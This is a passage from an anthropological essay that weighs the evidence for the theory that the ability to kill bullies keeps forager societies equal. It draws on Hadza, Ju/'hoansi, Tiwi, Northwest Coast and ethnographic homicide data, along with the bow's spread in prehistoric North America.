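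A neighbour who cannot prevent the killing can still identify the killer. This is a serious problem for Woodburn's lone attacker, who depends on secrecy to escape revenge. It matters much less to a group that has agreed on the killing, since the people who are awake may already know about the plan. A man acting alone would do better to wait until his victim goes hunting. The sleep study therefore weakens Woodburn's claim that a secret killer endangers sleepers, but not his claim that people are in danger of ambush in the bush.

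The study also provides a little evidence about fear. When the Hadza volunteers ranked five kinds of threat, 48.6% put lack of food first, 29.7% put other people first, and only 10.8% put animals first, although they slept in grass huts in lion country. However, the question did not separate campmates from outsiders, and the Hadza have neighbours who herd and farm on their land, so some of this fear may be of outsiders rather than campmates.

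### Hawkes's challenge

Boehm and Knauft saw meat sharing and the restraint of dominant men as evidence that humans are unusually good at cooperating. Hawkes disputes this, arguing that individual competition over large carcasses can produce equality without any group setting out to enforce it.

Hadza hunters kill or scavenge large animals that weigh 143 kg on average, but each hunter succeeds on only about one day in 29. When he does, men, women and children gather at the carcass and demand shares. The hunter's household usually keeps 10% or less. Better hunters spend more time hunting than others do but get no larger shares of other men's kills, so sharing does not appear to earn a hunter meat later. Hawkes concludes that the meat was never really the hunter's property. People take from a carcass much as they would from any other rich source of food, because the extra meat isn't worth the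 trouble of keeping them away.

Many of the people at the carcass are armed, so a fight over the meat could cause serious injuries. In simple models of animal conflict, contestants do better to avoid fights when serious injuries are likely and to settle disputes by an accepted convention instead. Hawkes reports that the Hadza often raise their voices over meat, but that she and her colleagues never saw a physical fight over it.

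Her explanation for the lack of rank depends on luck. Hunting is the achievement that interests everyone, and nobody succeeds often enough to stay ahead for long. If one man is twice as successful as the average hunter, the average man will still make the next kill about one time in three. Luck may keep the better man from boasting in a given week, but over a year he would bring in about 25 large animals and the average man about 12. The Hadza notice such differences. In Hawkes's own interviews, they ranked hunters fairly consistently from year to year.

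Luck also does not explain why a strong man who hunts badly does not live by seizing what others kill. Hawkes explains this by the presence of a crowd of armed claimants. Each claimant can make a fight too dangerous without forming an alliance against anyone, so her account conflicts more with Boehm's coalitions than with Woodburn's armed individuals.

Supporters of collective enforcement can point to evidence that people will give up money to punish unfairness. Gintis and colleagues cite the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Players in more than 30 countries often refuse offers below a quarter of the total. But results differed widely among fifteen small-scale societies. The Machiguenga of Peru refused only one of 70 offers, even though nearly three-quarters of the offers were a quarter of the total or less.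 Refusing a small gift is also far less dangerous than attacking an armed man. In the Hadza game that Baylor University describes, the worse-off players took food for themselves, which fits Hawkes better.

Aboriginal Australia shows that weapons and the absence of wealth are not enough to produce equality. In the dry centre of the continent, people hunted with spears in country much like that of the Hadza and were no richer, yet old men held power over young men and often had several wives. Hawkes attributes this to the extinction of Australia's large animals. The surviving species average no more than 40 kg, so a young hunter could no longer outshine his elders by bringing in a huge carcass.

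### Women without bows

The weapons in Woodburn's argument belong to men. Hadza women carry digging sticks, which can injure someone but are much less effective than a bow at a distance. Hawkes nevertheless found that women demand meat at a kill as men do, often by asking "where's mine?" Evidently, a person can successfully claim meat without a bow. Weapons may still matter, though, because a woman may have an armed husband or brother to support her.

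Hadza women have other sources of independence. They gather much of the food, and Hawkes found that children's weight gains depended on the foraging of their mothers and grandmothers. About a quarter of women of childbearing age are unmarried at any given time, and visitors over the past century have reported that either spouse can easily divorce the other. Because a woman can leave a domineering husband without going hungry, she has some of the freedom that the theory attributes to weapons.

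The distribution of weapons also does not predict how men and women get along. In both Hadza and Ju/'hoansi society, men have bows and women generally do not. Yet ethnographers have described relations between the sexes as egalitarian among the Ju/'hoansi and as segregated or even hostile among the Hadza. *Politics, sexual and non-sexual, in egalitarian society* notes that anthropologists still disagree about whether and how far men dominate women in foraging societies.

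This disagreement matters most for the version of the theory that relies on sleep. If anyone with a heavy stone can kill a sleeping man, a woman can kill her husband, and women should be able to restrain men about as well as men restrain one another. Where men have power over women, women's ability to kill in secret has not been enough to prevent it. One likely reason is that men support each other. Initiated Hadza men reserve certain parts of large animals for themselves and eat them out of sight of women and children. A woman who objected would have to face the men as a group.

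## Recorded killings of dominating men

A threat to kill bullies restrains them only if people sometimes carry it out. Ethnographers have recorded a few cases of foragers killing a man who had frightened the people around him, and many more killings that had little to do with domination. Woodburn's account of how the threat works implies that the typical killer of a bully acts alone and by stealth, while Boehm's implies that the camp agrees on the killing beforehand.

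### Two Ju/'hoan killers

The best documented case is /Twi, a Ju/'hoan man from the /Du/da area of the Kalahari, whom Richard Lee described in 1979 and again in *The Dobe Ju/'hoansi* (2013). /Twi killed a man in a spear fight in 1940 and another later that decade. The community then turned on him unanimously, which Lee calls rare. People ambushed and fatally wounded him in full daylight. As he lay dying, all the men shot poisoned arrows at him until, in one informant's words, "he looked like a porcupine". After he died, women as well as men stabbed his body with spears, which Lee interprets as a way of sharing responsibility for the death.

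The attackers outnumbered /Twi, surprised him and used poison, yet he killed a man and wounded a woman before he died. (In Lee's narrative /Twi had already killed three people before the ambush, but Lee's table of killings puts the third death during it.) Boehm (1999), in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, calls the execution impromptu and inefficient, a description that fits the casualties better than "ambush" does. The community was also slow to act. People may have lived with /Twi for months or years after his first killing, but Lee dates most killings only to a decade. Lee's table shows no revenge for /Twi's death.

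In the 1930s Gau, from Tsumkwe, killed a man from /Gausha with a spear, which started a long feud. His enemies attacked him in return, and he killed a second man. They attacked again at Zou/toma, where he killed a third man and they killed a woman bystander and another man of his group. In the 1940s a young man from outside the /Gausha groups killed Gau in a sneak attack.

Two attacks by groups had left four people dead and Gau alive. One young man then killed him by stealth, and Lee lists no other casualty from that attack. This supports Woodburn's view of how vulnerable even a dangerous man is, but Lee says only that the killing eliminated an unpopular man. He does not give the young man's motive or say whether anyone approved the killing in advance.

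Lee uses the word "execution" for killings that end a string of homicides, and he counts four of them, including /Twi's. In another, a man had died in a fight the day before. An ally of the dead man's son walked into the killer's camp and killed an older man whom people held responsible for starting the fight. The ally acted openly and alone, but the killing depended on the consent of both sides, and by general agreement the older man's supporters did not resist. The killing was meant to settle a score, and Lee does not describe the victim as a bully.

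### Cases from the Arctic and Australia

Boehm collected cases from other regions. One comes from Peter Freuchen, who knew some of the men in an Arctic colony of murderers and wife-stealers who had fled their own bands. One man there took another colonist's wife and taunted the husband, then took a second man's wife and forbade the husband to speak with her. One of the husbands and another man killed him. An aggrieved husband with a single helper is close to Woodburn's secret killer, but a colony of fugitives is a poor guide to ordinary camps. Boehm thinks such a colony probably had more than its share of aggressive men.

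For ordinary Arctic bands before colonial contact, Boehm relies on the anthropologist E. Adamson Hoebel. According to Hoebel, the whole group conspired to kill a man who murdered repeatedly, and it carefully chose the killers, usually from the man's male relatives. This account describes a general practice and gives no details of any one killing.

In Australia, the Iliaura wanted to be rid of a man who was "very quarrelsome and strong in magic", so they handed him over to a party of Arunta, a neighbouring people, who had come seeking revenge on the Iliaura. Under such an arrangement, the avengers kill the troublemaker and his own group agrees not to retaliate, which ends the quarrel between the two groups.

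Boehm also reports a case that counts against his theory. Early Scandinavian visitors to Greenland described a physically powerful shaman who had killed repeatedly. His frightened neighbours treated him with great respect, and nobody had acted against him by the time their reports end. Boehm accepts that many cases of successful domination would partly falsify his theory, but he knows of no nomadic band in which a man ruled by fear for his whole life. He supposes that someone eventually dealt with the shaman, or that the Greenlanders were exceptional. The visits were too short to show how the shaman's life ended, so the first guess relies on the theory that the case should test.

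| Man | Offence | How long people put up with him | Who decided and who attacked | Method | Others hurt, and revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /Twi, Kalahari | Killed two men | Months or years in the 1940s | The community decided, and many people attacked | Daytime ambush with poisoned arrows, then spears | One man killed and one woman wounded; no revenge listed |
| Gau, Kalahari | Killed three men | Through two failed attacks, 1930s to 1940s | One young man; no group decision mentioned | Sneak attack; weapon not stated | Nobody in the last attack; no revenge listed |
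| Wife-taker, Arctic colony | Took two men's wives | Long enough to take the second wife | One of the husbands and another man | Not stated | Not stated |
| Quarrelsome man, Iliaura | Quarrels and feared magic | Not stated | His own group decided, and Arunta avengers attacked | Handed over to his killers; weapon not stated | Agreement ruled out revenge |
| Shaman, Greenland | Killed repeatedly | Still alive when the reports end | Nobody | None | None |

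None of these dominating men is reported to have been killed while asleep, although sleep is central to Woodburn's argument about why nobody is safe. The recorded attacks took place in daylight or in circumstances that Lee and Boehm do not describe.

### Why a relative often does the killing

According to Boehm, a group often delegates the killing to a relative of the offender to prevent revenge. If one brother kills another, the people who would normally seek revenge belong to the killer's own family, and they would lose a second man by taking it. Choosing a relative also shows everyone that the family no longer protects the offender. A brother probably has practical advantages too, since he knows the man's habits and can get close to him without causing alarm.

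Other groups avoided revenge in different ways. The Iliaura agreed to let outsiders do the killing. The Ju/'hoansi who killed /Twi all shot or stabbed him, so his relatives could not single out anyone to blame.

Boehm calls killing by a relative the typical pattern, but he supports this mostly with general descriptions such as Hoebel's. Neither Lee nor Boehm describes a relative doing the killing for the group in any of the individual cases in the table. If the custom is as common as Boehm thinks, it poses a problem for the theory, because a bully with loyal brothers is much harder to remove. When Gau's enemies attacked at Zou/toma, two of the people around him died, but he survived.

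### Twenty-two Ju/'hoan killings

Lee's full list contains 22 killings between 1920 and 1955. All 25 killers were men, as were 19 of the 22 victims. Feuds account for 15 of the deaths, including those of /Twi, Gau and the men they killed. Of the other seven killings, four arose from adultery or a dispute over a wife, two happened in general brawls, and in one a young man killed his father's brother in a spear fight. Lee's four executions make up less than a fifth of the list, even if all of them count as a community removing a dangerous man.

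The list also shows that stealth helps aggressors. Besides Gau's death, Lee describes one killing as a sneak attack. In the 1940s a man killed another over the victim's wife, who ran away with the killer, then became frightened and returned alone. Here the man who wanted the wife made the secret attack, whereas in Woodburn's account fear of such an attack should protect a husband from a man who wants his wife.

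Open attacks were often dangerous for the attackers. In five of the 22 cases, a man whom others had attacked or accused killed someone in the fight that followed. One was an alleged adulterer who killed the husband accusing him but was wounded himself. Lee does not record how strong the killers and victims were, so his list cannot show whether weapons allow weak men to kill strong ones.

### How many societies report executions

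Lee's list covers one people in detail. *The moral consequences of social selection* (Boehm 2014) covers 50 mobile foraging societies of the kind Boehm thinks were most common in the late Pleistocene, before farming began. In 24 of them, ethnographers reported at least one case of a group killing someone as a punishment. Some summaries of Boehm's work refer to a database of 65 societies, but this count is out of 50.

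| Offence | Reports |
|---|---|
| Malicious sorcery | 11 |
| Repeated murder | 5 |
| Other tyrannical behaviour | 3 |
| Psychotic aggression | 2 |
| Incest, adultery or premarital sex | 6 |
| Breaking a taboo and endangering the group | 5 |
| Theft, or cheating over meat | 2 |
| Betraying the group, or another serious offence | 4 |
| Offence not specified | 7 |
| Total | 45 |

The table counts the societies reporting each offence, so one society can appear several times and a report may cover more than one death. Boehm groups sorcery, repeated murder, tyranny and psychotic aggression as intimidation of the group. With 21 reports, this is by far the most common reason for execution. He also says that nearly half of the 50 societies report killing a man who intimidated the group in one of these ways. That figure is too high, because only 24 societies report an execution for any offence, and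 the 21 reports of intimidation come from fewer than 21 societies.

More than half of those 21 reports concern sorcery. Some sorcerers did use their reputation to dominate people. Boehm's earlier book describes shamans of the Netsilik, an Arctic people, who threatened women with illness in order to have sex with them. But the same book describes an old woman in central Canada whom people suspected of using sorcery against a man who had rejected her. After he died, they killed her and her sons. In 1999 Boehm hesitated to treat the execution of witches as defence of equality, because people do not usually explain it in political terms. Excluding the sorcery cases, ten reports of intimidation remain, less than a quarter of the total.

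Boehm points out that most ethnographies cover only about a century and are far from complete. He predicts that over ten thousand years every society of mobile foragers would have executed a bully. That may be true, but an execution every few thousand years would not make anyone behave modestly, because the threat works only if people remember a killing or hear about one. Boehm argues that they do hear, since bands pass down stories of men who tried to dominate, both in their own band and in neighbouring ones. One execution could then restrain people in several camps for a generation or more.

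Boehm's coding shows how widespread executions are, but not how frequent. It also leaves out killings by individuals acting without the group's authorisation, because he was looking for punishment by groups. It therefore cannot be used to choose between his version of the theory and Woodburn's.

### A count of lethal events

Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, studied killings of every kind in 21 mobile forager societies. They took the societies from a standard sample that anthropologists use to compare cultures, and used other researchers' published ratings to avoid choosing the societies themselves. They recorded every killing in the main early ethnographies of each society and found 148 lethal events.

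The number of killers and victims was clear in 135 of these events. Of those, 55% involved one killer and one victim, 23% involved several killers and one victim, and 22% involved several killers and more than one victim. The Tiwi of Australia accounted for 69 of the 148 events, many of them part of a series of revenge killings between clans. Without the Tiwi, the share with one killer and one victim rises to 64%.

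Fry and Söderberg classified only three of the 148 events, or 2%, as executions within a group. Personal disputes, including quarrels over women, insults and stolen honey, accounted for half of all events. Some of the 23% in which several people killed one person were also private matters, such as a case in which a friend helped a husband kill his wife's lover.

The true share of executions may be higher than 2%. Fry and Söderberg wanted to know whether mobile foragers wage war, so they sorted motives from personal to communal and had no category for killing a bully. The husband in Freuchen's story would probably be listed under fights over a woman. Seventeen other events were revenge against a particular killer, and some of those could resemble the death of /Twi. Even if all seventeen did, executions would make up only about 14% of the total.

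A larger worry is that the early ethnographies missed many killings. Fry and Söderberg found four lethal events for the Ju/'hoansi, but Lee learned of 22 killings in and around one part of the Kalahari by questioning people. If ethnographers missed as much elsewhere, the count of 148 is far too low, and nobody knows whether they were more likely to miss executions or killings in private quarrels.

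The count also bears on whether women can use the threat of killing against men. In nine of the events a husband killed his wife, and in none did a wife kill her husband. Women took part in only 4% of killings. If anyone could easily kill a sleeping person, one would expect at least a few wives to have killed violent husbands.

### Why rare executions prove little

The number of executions depends on how many men try to dominate others and on how likely a camp is to kill each of them. Two executions in a hundred camps over thirty years could mean that only two men tried to dominate anyone and both were killed, so the threat of execution works very well. The same count could also mean that forty men tried and thirty-eight got away with it, so the threat hardly works. None of the three datasets counts the bullies whom people tolerated, so they can't be used to distinguish these cases.

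Fieldwork provides some evidence that few men dominated others for long. In 1964 Lee looked for the Ju/'hoan headmen that earlier writers had described, but people told him they had none. One man joked, "Each one of us is headman over himself." If there had been thirty-eight successful tyrants, Lee would probably have noticed them. But fear of execution is only one possible reason why there were so few, since people could also walk away from a domineering man or ignore him.

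Milder measures are much more common than killing. Peaceful Societies, a website about peoples with little violence, summarises the anthropologist Polly Wiessner's study of everyday punishment among the Ju/'hoansi. When nobody had been drinking, only 2% of the punishments she recorded involved violence. Groups were unanimous in their criticism only 34% of the time, because some people usually held back to show continued support for the person being criticised. Since groups were seldom unanimous even in criticism, the agreement to kill /Twi must have been hard to reach.

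A mid-century change in Ju/'hoan life comes close to a natural test. In 1948 a Tswana headman began to hear disputes in the Dobe area, where Lee worked, and there were no killings there between 1955 and the 1970s. If a camp needed to execute a bully every few years to stay equal, ambitious men should have begun to gain power during this lull, but Lee, who did his fieldwork then, found nobody who could give orders. However, men still had their poisoned arrows, many people remembered /Twi, and people could take a bully to court, so the lull is only weak evidence against the theory.

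The court's popularity is more revealing, because people who could remove troublemakers at little risk would have had less reason to welcome an outside judge. Lee explains that the court relieved people of having to resolve serious conflicts themselves under threat of retaliation.

### Old cases and reluctant witnesses

Most of the violence that Lee recorded had taken place 20 to 40 years before he asked about it. He first learned of it when people mentioned a killing in passing to date a marriage or a birth, and they gave him details only gradually and reluctantly. According to Peaceful Societies, nobody Lorna Marshall spoke with during her own work among the Ju/'hoansi remembered violence between bands, and their parents and grandparents hadn't remembered any either. Yet Lee's list includes years of fighting between Gau's group and the people of /Gausha, one of the places Marshall described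 most closely. Marshall did know that men had occasionally killed each other with poisoned arrows in quarrels.

People may forget quiet killings and retell spectacular ones, which would make executions look bloodier and more public than they usually were. Those who took part also have a reason to say afterwards that everybody agreed to the killing. Fear of colonial courts gave people a reason to keep quiet. South African authorities jailed Gau's younger brother for a killing in the 1950s, and Boehm suspects that colonial interference helps to explain why ethnographers recorded so few executions.

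There is no record of such killings from earlier periods. Wrangham, whose theory of human evolution depends on them, concedes in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* that the frequency of executions in the Pleistocene is unknown. He also notes that nobody has formally modelled his assumption that subordinates always gain from killing a selfish dominant man when they can do so with little risk or effort.

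### Secret or collective

The cases fit the collective version better in one respect, because other people's consent mattered in most of them. The community turned on /Twi together, the Iliaura gave up their own man, and the older Ju/'hoan man's supporters let him die. Consent also explains why these killings did not lead to more revenge, as a purely private murder would be expected to.

The recorded killings give much less support to the idea that a group can kill a dangerous man in the open at little risk. Gau's enemies tried twice to kill him and failed, and /Twi killed one person even though his attackers surprised him. Wrangham's claim that planning makes such killings easy and safe does not fit the best documented example. Surprise mattered at least as much as numbers, and one or two people were sometimes enough to kill a man once others had stopped protecting him.

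Woodburn's secret killer is harder to find, partly because a killer who stayed secret would not be recorded. Lone killers carried out more than half of the lethal events that Fry and Söderberg counted, but usually in personal quarrels. Lee's list allows the fairest comparison of the two versions because he tried to record every killing, not only punishments. Two men on his list had each killed three times. A crowd killed one of them, and a lone attacker killed the other.

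## Comparing societies by who holds the weapons and who is protected

If killability keeps people equal, societies should be less equal where only a few people hold the weapons, or where some people are too well protected to be killed easily. Counting executions can understate the effect of the threat of being killed, because a threat that works leads to few killings. Comparing societies avoids this problem, because the threat should still affect which societies have rulers.

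Weapons alone cannot explain why some forager societies were egalitarian and others ranked, because the best-known ranked foragers had weapons too. Weapons may still be necessary for equality, but something else, such as protection, must explain why some armed foragers had ranks.

### Armed foragers with nobles, slaves or elders

The peoples of the Northwest Coast of North America, including the Tlingit, the Haida and the Nuu-chah-nulth, lived by fishing, hunting and gathering. They stored dried salmon and wintered in villages of large plank houses. Free men had bows, spears, clubs and daggers, yet these societies had hereditary nobles, commoners and slaves. Leland Donald's *Aboriginal Slavery on the Northwest Coast of North America* (1997) describes slavery there as widespread and harsh. Most slaves were captives from raids or the children of captives, and an owner could kill a slave without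 punishment.

Many slaves slept under the same roof as their owners, so an owner was as vulnerable at night as anyone in a forager camp. But a slave who killed his owner had little chance of surviving, because he was far from home, had no relatives nearby to shelter him and would have faced the owner's whole household. Owners were therefore not killable by their slaves in the theory's sense.

Commoners are a harder case for the theory because they were free, armed and often related to the chief. A chief controlled his house's fishing places and stores, but a commoner with relatives elsewhere could leave and work for another house. Either commoners' weapons or their freedom to leave could explain why chiefs had much less power over them than over slaves.

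At least one chief feared assassination. John Jewitt, an English blacksmith whom the Nuu-chah-nulth chief Maquinna held as a slave from 1803 to 1805, wrote in his *Narrative* (1815) that Maquinna came to fear a revolt, or a plot by leading men, including his own elder brother. Maquinna had Jewitt and another captive guard him with cutlasses and pistols because he did not trust his own men. He evidently felt the threat that Woodburn describes, but he found guards and remained chief. Captives suited the job because they had no relatives in the village to plot with and depended on him for their lives.

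In parts of Aboriginal Australia, old men had power over young men without any stored wealth. *The Tiwi of North Australia* (Hart and Pilling 1960) describes a people on two islands off the north coast. Fathers promised their infant daughters to men who could be useful allies, so a few old men had a dozen wives or more while most men under thirty had none. When an old man accused a young one of seducing a wife, he threw spears at him in public. The young man was supposed to dodge for a while and then let a spear wound him. If he fought back, other old men picked up their spears and joined the accuser.

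All these men were armed, but the old men supported one another. Fry and Söderberg's count shows that the Tiwi were willing to kill. Enforcement by coalitions can evidently uphold inequality as well as prevent it. A young Tiwi man also had a reason to be patient. He could expect wives of his own if he lived long enough, and a revolt would have destroyed the position he was waiting for.

Some other Australian foragers were more equal. *The Evolution of Equality* points out that the foragers of the central and western deserts differ widely from one another, although they live in similar country and all eat their food soon after getting it. The Martu, one of these peoples, fit most of the paper's definition of strong egalitarianism. Spears were common across the region, so they cannot explain the difference. The Martu are also hard to reconcile with Hawkes's view that old men's power resulted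 from the extinction of Australia's large animals, because the Martu have no large animals to hunt either.

### Mobility, storage and sharing as alternatives

The conditions that might keep foragers equal usually occur together. Comparing the Hadza with a kingdom cannot show which conditions matter, because the two societies differ in all of them.

One rival explanation is mobility. As Thomson and colleagues describe it, anyone who feels oppressed can join another camp, so a would-be ruler loses his subjects even if nobody dares to attack him. Frequent moves also limit property to what people can carry. A second explanation is that foragers have little to store, so an ambitious man has nothing to reward followers with. A third is that people who need one another's food in bad years insist on equality, because anyone who gets far ahead might stop sharing.

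The //Gana and the Ju/'hoansi, two neighbouring peoples of the Kalahari, provide a closer comparison. The anthropologist Elizabeth Cashdan reported in 1980 that the //Gana lacked the strong sharing and levelling customs of the Ju/'hoansi, and that inequalities had begun to appear among the //Gana. Her explanation does not require any difference in weapons, since she attributed the contrast to the //Gana depending less on their neighbours in a drought, because they combined foraging with farming and wage labour and stored food and water.

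Ju/'hoansi depend on neighbours most when food runs short. They exchange gifts with partners in distant areas, a custom called *hxaro*, and can move to a partner's area when their own food fails. Between 1996 and 1998, when the mangetti nut crop partly failed, they went through two "hungry months" in which hunting supplied more than 80% of their calories. Polly Wiessner recorded 235 punishments among them, of which 167 (71%) concerned people who had not met their economic obligations. Everyday punishment therefore seems to deal mostly with stinginess and much less with attempts to rule.

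Grant McCall, who co-wrote *The Evolution of Equality*, asked unemployed Ju/'hoansi why they complained so loudly about wage earners who hoarded money, even when they had little to gain. They answered that people with more would otherwise feel free to refuse them when it mattered. Many also feared that a rich person could stop depending on others. Such wealth needs no guards and does not protect its owner from arrows, but it keeps him from going hungry if his neighbours shun him, so they have less power over him.

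The same paper gives weapons a limited role. It suggests that free movement and equal access to food and weapons may account for "weak" egalitarianism, in which nobody has much more wealth or power than others, while the need for insurance against bad years accounts for "strong" egalitarianism, in which people constantly enforce sharing and modesty. This division is plausible. The killability theory is mainly about why nobody can command others, which is closer to the weak form, but mobility is a rival explanation for that.

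The explanations make different predictions for societies in which the usual conditions do not occur together.

| Explanation | Where equality should last | Where equality should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Killability | Settled people with stores, if everyone is armed and nobody has protection | Mobile people without stores, if a few control the weapons |
| Mobility | Unarmed people who can easily leave | Armed people who have nowhere to go |
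| Nothing to store | People without stores, even if they are settled or unarmed | Armed, mobile people with stores |
| Dependence on sharing | People who need others' food in bad years | People who have their own reserves |

The Tiwi had spears and stored no food, but they could not easily leave their islands. Their inequality best fits the idea that mobility keeps people equal, unless wives count as wealth. The difference between slaves and commoners on the Northwest Coast fits this idea too, though commoners were also better armed. Two cases cannot settle the question, and old men held power in the Australian desert even though people there could move, which counts against mobility as a complete explanation.

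### Wealth that pays for guards

In response to the objection that some foragers have ranks, Gintis and colleagues argue that a ruler can use stored wealth to gain allies and guards. Even if every man has a bow, that no longer makes the ruler killable, because attackers must first get past his guards.

A man does not need many guards, since by Lanchester's square law four can be enough against five attackers. A Hadza hunter keeps too little of the meat he kills to support four guards, but a chief with a winter's supply of dried salmon could. Because guards are armed and stand close to the man they protect, he has to make sure that they gain more if he lives than if he dies.

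Gintis and colleagues note that farming and private land led to high political inequality in only a few societies, and that early farming societies were no more economically stratified than hunter-gatherers. They also say that many people of the Pleistocene stored some food while remaining mobile and strongly egalitarian. In their view, people seldom accept rule by force unless their culture makes it seem legitimate, for example through religion or patriarchy. A ruler may also need to spend less on guards when people believe he should rule.

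The Australian elders are a problem for this account because Gintis and colleagues treat accumulated wealth as a precondition for a dominance hierarchy. The old Tiwi men did not need to pay guards, since each had wives to protect and so had a reason to defend the others. Counting wives as wealth would stretch the term to cover almost any advantage. The precondition seems instead to be reliable allies, and stored wealth is one way for a dominant man to get them.

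Woodburn wrote that inequalities can be dangerous for those who benefit from them "where means of effective protection are lacking". His claim that protection against ambush is impossible therefore applies to people like the Hadza, not to every society. This makes his theory more accurate but harder to refute, because a supporter can look for some form of protection in any armed society that has rulers and will probably find one. A fair test would have to measure protection first, by counting guards or recording who sleeps behind a wall, before identifying who gives orders.

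The dates of the first ranked societies matter too. Gintis and colleagues place delayed-return societies mostly within the last 10,000 years, though they allow that some coastal ones may be older, with sites now under the sea. According to Thomson and colleagues, Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki proposed a rival view in 2022, that settled and stratified foragers existed long before farming and were more common than anthropologists have assumed. If they are right, ranks coexisted with hunting weapons for much longer, and the Northwest Coast is less of an exception.

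### The bow in prehistoric North America

When a new weapon arrives, researchers can compare societies in the same region before and after. North American hunters used the atlatl, or spear-thrower, for thousands of years before the bow replaced it. In 2013, Bingham and colleagues introduced a set of regional studies on whether the bow had changed how people lived together.

They compared two theories. Their own, social coercion theory, holds that the bow made punishment easier. It predicts that larger societies with more productive economies appeared soon after the bow where the local food supply allowed, and that warfare increased later, once growing populations had filled the land. The warfare theory holds that the bow first led to more fighting between groups, which favoured larger groups. It predicts that warfare increased before societies became more complex, or at about the same time.

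Bingham and colleagues support their theory partly by ruling out other causes. North America's climate changed at much the same time as Eurasia's, but its large settled societies appeared about 10,000 years later. The researchers also find little evidence that population growth surged everywhere before these societies appeared. Farming cannot be the common cause because some of the new societies, including the Chumash of California and the Calusa of Florida, lived largely on fish and other wild food.

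The killability theory implies that the bow should have made societies more equal, because even a weak or unpractised person can use it from hiding, which should make everyone easier to kill. Reed and Geib (2013) write in *Sedentism, Social Change, Warfare, and the Bow in the Ancient Pueblo Southwest* that an archer can shoot while crouching in cover or from inside a small room, whereas an atlatl user needs one or two metres of clear space and a step or two forward. Geib also found that most schoolchildren could hit a target with a bow after a few shots but struggled with the atlatl.

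Archaeologists disagree about how easy the bow is to use. WBGO (2017) reported on work by the researcher Grund, who considers the bow the harder weapon to use and suggests that people adopted it as they turned to smaller game. If the bow takes years to learn, good archers have an advantage over everyone else, and the case that it made societies more equal is weaker.

The regional sequences varied widely.

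| Region | Arrival of the bow | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pueblo Southwest | AD 100–400 in places, general by about 500 | More settled life, then warfare after about 650–700 |
| Northern Channel Islands, California | AD 650–900 | Larger settlements, then hereditary inequality in 900–1300 |
| Midwest | About AD 300 | Households dispersed and social complexity declined at first |
| Lower Southeast | About AD 300 | People gathered where wild food was concentrated |
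| Much of California and the Great Basin | Between about 2,300 and 1,300 years ago | Groups became smaller and families stored their own food |

In the Southwest, the order of events fits social coercion better than warfare as an explanation. Reed and Geib describe two massacres from before the bow arrived and none from the first few centuries after it. Later, at Sacred Ridge in Colorado, attackers killed at least 35 people at one time. Bingham and colleagues had predicted this delay before warfare increased. However, Pueblo people also took up pottery, beans and better varieties of maize during these centuries, and any of these could have helped them settle down. Reed and Geib describe the bow as one of several causes of greater complexity.

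The delay may also be shorter than they thought. *Rapid adoption of bow technology across western North America ∼1,400 years ago* (2026) analysed 140 radiocarbon dates from 136 weapons made of wood and other organic materials, and dates the bow's arrival to about AD 600. According to Kent State University's *Cracking a 1,400-Year-Old Prehistoric Mystery*, the bow replaced the atlatl almost at once in California and the Southwest.

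If those dates are right, Pueblo people adopted the bow at about the time they settled down, and warfare increased only 50 to 100 years later. The theories would then be much harder to tell apart. But organic weapons rarely survive, so the earliest bows may be missing from the sample. Reed and Geib report unmistakable arrowheads from a site dating to the AD 300s or earlier, and pieces of bows and arrows from houses that tree rings date to AD 470–520.

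The Channel Islands come closest to a direct test of equality, and the result counts against the killability theory. In *Sociopolitical Effects of Bow and Arrow Technology in Prehistoric Coastal California*, Kennett, Lambert and colleagues (2013) conclude that hereditary inequality appeared after the bow. They attribute it to punishment within groups combined with warfare between groups, at a time of growing population and an unstable climate. Having more people with better weapons did not stop some families from passing down higher rank, possibly because war made people depend on leaders or because the crowded islands left them nowhere to go.

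In the Midwest the bow had nearly the opposite effect. In *Social Complexity and the Bow in the Eastern Woodlands*, Blitz and Porth (2013) argue that the bow and food production together let households live independently. People dispersed, and the Hopewell culture declined. In the lower Southeast, where people gathered around rich sources of wild food, the bow did not make households independent. Blitz and Porth conclude that its effects depended on the environment and local history.

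Robert Bettinger found a similar effect farther west. In *Effects of the Bow on Social Organization in Western North America*, Bettinger (2013) estimates that the bow at least doubled a hunter's chance of success. Reliable hunting let people live in smaller groups of closer relatives. Bettinger (2016) explains that people in larger groups had been reluctant to gather foods that took a lot of work, such as acorns, because others who did less of the work would eat an equal share. In small family groups this problem disappeared, and families began to treat the plant food they gathered as their own. In *Aboriginal Sociopolitical Groups in California and the Great Basin*, Bettinger (2015) calls the result "orderly anarchy".

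These families had bows and stored food but formed only very small political units, which counts against the idea that storage alone produces rulers. The small units fit the killability theory, since everyone was armed, but Bettinger does not rely on fear of attack to explain them. A family that hunts reliably and owns its winter food does not need a patron, so nobody can gain power over it by controlling its supplies. This explanation also fits the Midwest. Where the bow made people more equal, it may have done so by helping them feed themselves.

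Smaller groups are a more serious problem for Bingham and colleagues, who expected societies to grow. Their prediction applies only where the food supply allows growth, which explains some failures but not those in California, where acorns were plentiful. In *Theory testing in prehistoric North America* (2013), Bingham and Souza reply that several apparent refutations can be interpreted differently and lead to new, testable predictions. That reply is reasonable if archaeologists test the new predictions, but the original prediction did not hold everywhere.

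Which bows to count is also open to question. *The Bow and Arrow in Northern North America* (2013) identifies at least four waves of bow use, beginning 12,000, 4,500, 2,400 and about 1,300 years ago. Bingham and colleagues regard some earlier bows as primitive and treat a later, more powerful type as decisive. Unless they can define that type by its range or power, they risk counting a bow as advanced only because a larger society followed it.

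### Cavalry, mass infantry and firearms

In later history, the cost of weapons often determined who could fight. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski introduced the military participation ratio, the proportion of a population that takes part in war or is available for it. He argued that societies become more equal as this proportion rises, because rulers who need many soldiers have to treat ordinary people better. This overlaps with the killability theory, but in Andreski's account soldiers can bargain by refusing to fight for the ruler, even if they have no chance of killing him.

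Gintis and colleagues quote a similar argument from Aristotle's *Politics*. He thought cavalry favoured oligarchy, since only rich men could afford horses, while light infantry and navies favoured democracy. The history of medieval Europe partly supports him. Armoured horsemen dominated war in western Europe from the Carolingian period, and a landed warrior class dominated society. English archers and Swiss pikemen later defeated them repeatedly, but the foot soldiers did not gain power as a result. Kings and princes hired mercenaries with muskets, and from the fifteenth century they used cannon to strengthen the state.

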